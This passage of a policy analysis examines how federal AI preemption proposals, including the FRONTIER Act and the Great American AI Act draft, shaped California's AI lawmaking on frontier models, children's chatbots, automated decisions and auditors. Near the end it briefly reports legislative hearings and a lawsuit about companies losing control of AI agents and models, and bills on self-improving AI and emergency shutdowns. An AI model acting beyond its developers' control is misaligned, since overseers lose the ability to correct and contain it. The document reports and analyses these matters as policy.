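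Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office gave more specific reasons for replacing state laws. AB 2013 applies to developers of every size, including startups and people who share their models freely, while the draft would concentrate reporting duties on the largest companies. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules alongside the Justice Department, so protection would not depend on one federal agency. The preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it, which would force Congress to revisit the subject.

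On 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the draft's preemption clause. The Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) gives the party breakdown as 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort with Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican. Bauer-Kahan was the only Californian to sign the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) helped organize. Wiener, McNerney and Steve Padilla are not on the list, though this may only reflect how the organizers gathered names. The letter was more evenly bipartisan than the California letter of May 2025, which had three Republican signatories.

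The signers complained that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". This is wrong for SB 53, because the draft would make that law's main requirements national and add regular outside audits and fines of up to $1 million a day. But the complaint is fair for SB 942, California's watermarking law, because voluntary standards would replace part of it.

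They also warned, more persuasively, that technology companies would use the clause in court against laws that Congress did not intend to preempt. Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and checking whether it is safe enough to release. A state law on what a chatbot may say to a child governs a product in use, but a company could argue that the only way to comply is to train the model differently. The draft expressly protects laws on use and deployment, so the company might well lose, though perhaps only after years in court.

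### The FRONTIER Act

After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from imposing new catastrophic-risk obligations on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve laws protecting minors, general laws, and rules for companies and people who use AI. AB 2013, which covers training data, would probably survive.

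The critics had thus won a concession. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored both versions, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the bill. State legislators had made some of the same objections, but none of the sponsors credited the legislators' letter in their statements.

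Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected because preemption would begin at once, while the private auditors meant to check the companies would take years to become established. The new bill also dropped the three-year limit, so the states' loss of power would be smaller but permanent.

The sponsors' wording leaves some doubt about whether the bill would preempt SB 53. Trahan's office names SB 53 as a target, but the bill would bar "new substantive obligations", and a court might find that SB 53's obligations are not new because it was already law.

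On 19 November, Trahan proposed a much larger change, which she called "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. This is close to what Bonta had asked for a year earlier. It would also weaken companies' main reason for wanting the bill, since they could again face different rules in different states. Somebody would have to decide which state laws are "more protective", which is hard when one state requires more audits and another requires faster incident reports.

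Congress had passed none of these bills by the end of November 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed will lapse in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Senate negotiators who were drafting their own preemption bill in September face the same deadline.

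### Three California measures under four federal plans

SB 53, SB 243 and AB 1018 regulate different things, so the federal plans would affect them very differently.

| | 2025 moratorium | Lawsuits under the order | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (most capable models) | Unenforceable | Exposed | Largely replaced by federal rules | Intended target |
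| SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Unenforceable | Exposed | Survives | Survives |
| AB 1018 (consequential decisions) | Unenforceable if enacted | Exposed if enacted | Some testing duties at risk | Probably survives |

The moratorium would have covered SB 53, SB 243 and AB 1018. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists its targets as AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, which are the respective subjects of the three measures. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) describes the exceptions as narrow, and none of them clearly fits these measures.

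The order's task force can challenge any state AI law that conflicts with the president's policy, but it needs a legal ground for each challenge. It could argue that SB 53 forces companies to speak or regulates a national market. SB 243 also compels disclosures, though requiring companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine is a modest demand. The task force cannot challenge AB 1018 unless the bill becomes law. It could then use the equal protection argument used in Colorado if the law made companies correct unintended disparities between groups.

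The Great American AI Act draft would preempt most of SB 53, because SB 53's safety frameworks largely concern what developers do before release. Read literally, the draft might leave in place SB 53's duty to report incidents after release, though the draft's sponsors clearly meant to replace that duty with a federal one. SB 243 would survive.

AB 1018's notice and appeal requirements would survive under the draft because they concern people who are already subject to a system's decisions. Whether its testing requirements survive could depend on how a tool is built. If a company builds a hiring tool on a model that somebody else has already released, the draft treats that model as deployed, and California could still require tests of the tool. If the company first fine-tunes the model, or trains it further for the task, the draft treats the company as a developer, and a state rule requiring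 tests before release might be preempted. California's testing rules could therefore cover one employer's hiring tool but not a similar tool bought by another.

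## How the federal threat affected California's lawmaking

Congress enacted none of these plans, but the threat could still have changed what California passed. Legislators could have dropped or weakened bills because they expected federal law or a federal lawsuit to defeat them (deterrence). They could have moved toward subjects that the federal proposals exempted, especially child safety (redirection). Or they could have written laws for Congress to copy, so that any national law would at least resemble California's (template-building).

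Deterrence is the hardest effect to detect, because a legislator who drops a bill for fear of federal action has little reason to admit it, and nobody can count the bills that were never written. The timing of decisions and the fate of similar bills are better evidence than legislators' public statements.

### AB 1018 and deterrence

AB 1018, Bauer-Kahan's bill on automated decisions about people, is the likeliest case of the federal threat deterring California legislators. By September 2025 it had passed the Assembly and two Senate committees. But on 12 September, in the last hours of that year's session, Bauer-Kahan made it a "two-year bill", delaying any Senate vote until 2026.

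LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation* reports that she wanted more time to talk with Governor Newsom and with more than 70 opponents. The opponents included hospitals, business groups, large technology companies and the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state courts and estimated that the bill would cost the state up to $300 million a year. Legislative staff also expected it to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the real cost was unclear because the state's technology department had reported in May that no state agency used high-risk automated systems. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a group that sponsored the bill, thought it could have passed and that its supporters paused to work with the governor. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) also cites industry opposition as a cause.

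LAist mentions federal pressure only as background, and the timing suggests it was. The Senate had removed the moratorium from the budget bill ten weeks earlier, and Trump signed his executive order three months later. Bauer-Kahan had also been trying to pass a law of this kind for three years, so her efforts had begun to fail before Congress considered a moratorium.

One opponent, Andreessen Horowitz, did make an argument familiar from Washington. It objected that the bill would impose costs "well beyond" California's borders, which is close to its constitutional case against state AI laws. But the firm was trying to persuade legislators in Sacramento, as were dozens of other groups with ordinary concerns about cost.

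The evidence that the federal threat deterred California legislators is stronger for 2026. That spring, Colorado weakened its law on algorithmic discrimination, one of the closest existing laws to AB 1018, after the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against it. AB 1018 stayed in the Senate's inactive file until 21 August, ten days before the session ended, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. The revived bill was much narrower, according to *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), a notice to members of the business council OCBC. One amendment added an exemption tied to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Senators amended the bill again on 28 August but never passed it, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists it as dead.

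The legislature passed two bills that summer that raised legal risks similar to those of AB 1018. SB 947 restricts employers' use of automated systems to discipline or fire workers, and SB 503 requires developers of AI tools for doctors to look for biased results. Their passage makes it less likely that Bauer-Kahan's colleagues looked at Colorado and decided AB 1018 wasn't worth a federal lawsuit. Legislators who were afraid to regulate automated decisions or bias would probably have hesitated over these bills too.

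The more obvious difference is that AB 1018 would have affected more organizations than SB 947. It covered hiring, housing, health care, education, insurance, lending and criminal justice, so almost every large institution in the state had a reason to oppose it. SB 947 covered only employers. Federal pressure may have lost AB 1018 a few votes in 2026, but industry opposition, cost and the need to satisfy Newsom are enough to explain why it failed.

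### Children and chatbots

The December 2025 order told White House advisers to exempt state child-safety laws from the preemption statute they were drafting. The next year, California legislators did a lot of work on children and chatbots. Steve Padilla proposed a four-year ban on chatbot toys for children under 12, and Bauer-Kahan planned a new bill to protect children from AI chatbots, according to Axios' *Inside California's upcoming year in AI* (2026).

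On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which strengthens SB 243, the 2025 companion chatbot law. The new law requires companies to assess the risks their companion chatbots pose to children and to submit to independent child-safety audits, and it sets default limits on how long a child can chat. No other state requires such assessments and audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

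Legislators were interested in the subject before the exemption existed, although their focus on it looks like redirection. SB 243 became law before Trump signed the order. Newsom had also already vetoed AB 1064, Bauer-Kahan's first attempt to regulate children's chatbots, in 2025 because he thought its restrictions were broad enough to amount to "a total ban" on AI use by minors. Her plan for 2026 was mostly a second attempt at this.

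Bauer-Kahan has blamed the loss of AB 1064 on lobbying. In February 2026 she told a conference that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session, "so it didn't make it to the governor's desk". That can't be quite right, since the bill reached Newsom and he vetoed it. But Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) partly supports her wider complaint. Google spent more than $3 million on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025 and Meta nearly $5 million, with big increases in the second half of the year. Both listed AB 1064 among the bills they worked on.

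Bauer-Kahan also faced competition within California, where OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, were trying to put their own measure on children and AI before voters. She told Axios that the measure's enforcement was "not the enforcement that I would like to see" and complained that she had not been able to help draft it. She wanted something more "meaningful" but did not specify what. Because she considered the measure too weak, she would have had a good reason to write a bill in 2026 even if Trump had never signed an order.

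The exemption also gave these bills little protection, since it did not cover federal lawsuits and the White House's March framework would limit it to general laws. SB 1119 covers one kind of AI product. A legislator mainly trying to avoid preemption would have done better to write a general law about products sold to children.

### Bills outside the exemptions

California legislators continued to regulate AI in areas other than children's safety, which suggests that federal pressure did not push them toward that subject. On 30 September 2026, his last day to act on bills, Newsom signed several laws to protect workers from AI (ABC News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, describes them as limits on how the technology can be used to fire, overrule or monitor workers. That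 description matches SB 947 and two other bills, one protecting health workers who override AI recommendations and one on workplace surveillance.

SB 947 bars employers from relying only on an automated system when they discipline or fire someone. If they rely mainly on one, a person has to corroborate the result. Newsom had vetoed a different version, McNerney's SB 7, in 2025. He therefore became more willing to regulate automated firing after Trump threatened to sue states over their AI laws, which is the opposite of what deterrence would predict. (The new bill was also different from the old one, so the threat may have had nothing to do with it.)

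Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. In June 2026 she and McNerney agreed to amend it to work with his SB 813, which sets rules for independent organizations that assess AI systems, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). Newsom had signed both bills by 11 September, according to Fox-Sowell's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

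At the same time, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would stop states from imposing new catastrophic-risk audits on AI developers. But AB 1405 puts its main duties on auditors, not developers, and SB 813 regulates the organizations that do the assessing, so both laws might survive the federal bill. Bauer-Kahan and McNerney may have designed them that way, but they also had a simpler reason to avoid mandatory audits, since industry opponents had forced an audit requirement out of SB 53 the year before.

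The legislature also passed SB 1000, which would apply California's watermarking law, SB 942, to more companies, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). The vote came less than three months after the draft Great American AI Act proposed preempting part of SB 942.

AB 412, Bauer-Kahan's copyright bill, is the main exception. It would have made AI developers disclose more about the copyrighted works they use for training. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed it as a threat to small developers, and Mullin (2025), in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, celebrated when it became a two-year bill in July 2025. Neither Wiley nor Tobey and colleagues include it in their summaries of what the legislature passed in 2026, so it apparently died when the session ended. But it first stalled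 within weeks of the moratorium's defeat, when the federal threat was weak. Federal law also mainly governs copyright, so a state copyright bill would have been legally risky under any president.

### The Stanford hearing

Three days before Trump signed the order, Bauer-Kahan's committee and the Senate Judiciary Committee held a joint hearing on AI and copyright at Stanford. Legislators there discussed preemption openly and cited it as a reason to keep legislating.

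Thomas Umberg, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, said a federal standard would be better but added, "That's not going to happen," according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025). People had urged him not to regulate AI because California's rules would become the national standard. "Well, that's like catnip for me," he said. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who wrote the training data law AB 2013, had been in Washington two weeks earlier to fight preemption. She predicted that if Congress blocked the states, it would do nothing itself. Assemblymember Gail Pellerin promised that limits on the state's power would not happen "on our watch".

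Miller (2025), in *Calif. lawmakers push for AI regulations after Trump threatens preemption*, described the legislators as undeterred. They sounded undeterred, but defying Trump before an audience of California artists carries little political risk, and AB 412 still failed.

Speakers at the hearing also raised a reason for caution that had little to do with Trump. Irwin said that AB 2013 had originally covered copyright, but that the subject turned out to be "so incredibly complex". Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, welcomed California's willingness to set a standard but thought the federal courts were doing "a pretty good job" with the 65 lawsuits then pending against generative AI companies. Legislators who agreed with her might have preferred to wait for the courts to rule.

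### SB 53 as a template

SB 53 is the best evidence that California legislators were writing a template for laws elsewhere, though most of the law's history is about California itself. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Scott Wiener's earlier and much stricter bill on the most capable AI models. Newsom accepted in his veto message that a California-only approach might be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress", but he wanted one based on better evidence. He appointed a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025. In July, Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill that drew on the group's recommendations, according to his statement *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

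This was eight days after the US Senate voted down the moratorium. The vote may have made the bill seem more worthwhile, but Newsom had started the process months before the moratorium existed.

The bill then became weaker. Bauer-Kahan's committee lists the changes in its *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) and explains that they were meant "to address opposition concerns":

- Wiener dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.
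- The strictest duties would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Several kinds of incident would count only if they caused actual harm.

The amendments also barred cities and counties from regulating the most capable models. California legislators were thus preempting their own local governments while opposing preemption in Washington. These positions are legally consistent because cities get their powers from the state, while states do not get theirs from Congress. But the argument for a single set of rules is much the same in both cases, and the legislators evidently accepted it for rules set by the state.

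SB 53 also allows for federal rules. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the office may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if it is at least as strict as California's standard and addresses catastrophic risk. The committee thought this "may lay the framework for a national standard" for reporting incidents.

This is a small version of a federal floor. It also addresses part of the complaint about a patchwork, because a company would not have to report the same incident under two sets of rules. But the clause would be useful even if nobody in Congress wanted to preempt state laws, so it is not clear that the federal threat prompted it.

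Wiener promoted SB 53 as a model in a speech in Washington in February 2026, while running for Congress. He said it would be a "good national standard" but should not be the only one, because AI is "constantly evolving", according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption*. He also predicted that the audits he had given up might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

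Four months later, the draft Great American AI Act copied SB 53's main requirements but barred states from going further. A state that writes a law Congress can copy gains influence over the federal rules, but it also makes preemption easier to defend, because supporters can point out that the state's protections will survive. This is especially risky when the state law is modest. Wiener had weakened SB 53 to make it acceptable to Newsom and the industry, and he plainly did not want those compromises to become permanent.

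Other states followed California sooner than Congress did. In September 2025, the committee compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act. The New York bill had penalties of up to $30 million for repeat offenses and gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gave them 15 days for most incidents. MultiState (2025) suggested that New York's governor could ask for amendments to bring the two closer together, which would help answer the criticism that state laws were a patchwork. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most capable models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

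SB 53 became a template. The federal threat gave legislators one more reason to want that, but Umberg's remark about catnip suggests they hardly needed another.

### From the October hearing to the December bills

By the autumn of 2026 Newsom was citing federal inaction as a reason for California to do more. In September he ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on AI safety. "We have to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership," he told reporters on 30 September, and he did not rule out calling a special session of the legislature before he left office in January. On the same day he ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence" after Trump told American diplomats to say "super intelligence". The federal threat, if it affected Newsom at all, may have provoked him. He was also considering a run for president, so a fight with Trump over AI was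 probably useful to him.

On 27 October Bauer-Kahan's committee held an oversight hearing on SB 53 and questioned company executives about cases in which they had lost control of AI agents. She said it was not acceptable to release such models "and then accept the consequences". She promised that Democrats would put forward a package of bills "comprehensive in its protection of our communities" as soon as the legislature returned (Leathley 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

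The first bills came on 7 December, the day the new session opened. State senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta announced one to slow AI development. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes it as setting "speed limits". Developers of the most capable models would have to publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). If progress became fast enough to threaten security or the developers' control of their systems, the Office of Emergency Services could limit research, restrict the use of AI to automate it, or delay a company's internal use of a new model.

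McNerney proposed a temporary pause on AI that improves itself. The senators' package also includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Proposals for audits returned too, roughly when Wiener had predicted. The Assure Act would put outside safety auditors inside major AI companies, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

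These bills go far beyond SB 53, which mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing. They also regulate the development of AI models, the subject the White House most wanted to stop states from regulating. California legislators began the new session with these bills, which suggests that they were not trying to avoid federal preemption.

The sponsors' reported concern was losing control of AI. Bonta connected Becker's bill to a lawsuit he filed against OpenAI in November, which accused the company of losing control of models it was developing and being slow to disclose it. Focal News reports no discussion of preemption.

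The sponsors may also have been bolder in December because they had less to fear. In January, Bauer-Kahan had dismissed the White House's threats to sue and told Axios that Congress was "a much bigger threat". Eleven months later, Congress had still not passed a preemption bill, and Democrats were about to take control of the House. But reduced fear in December cannot explain the worker and auditor laws, which Newsom signed before the November elections.
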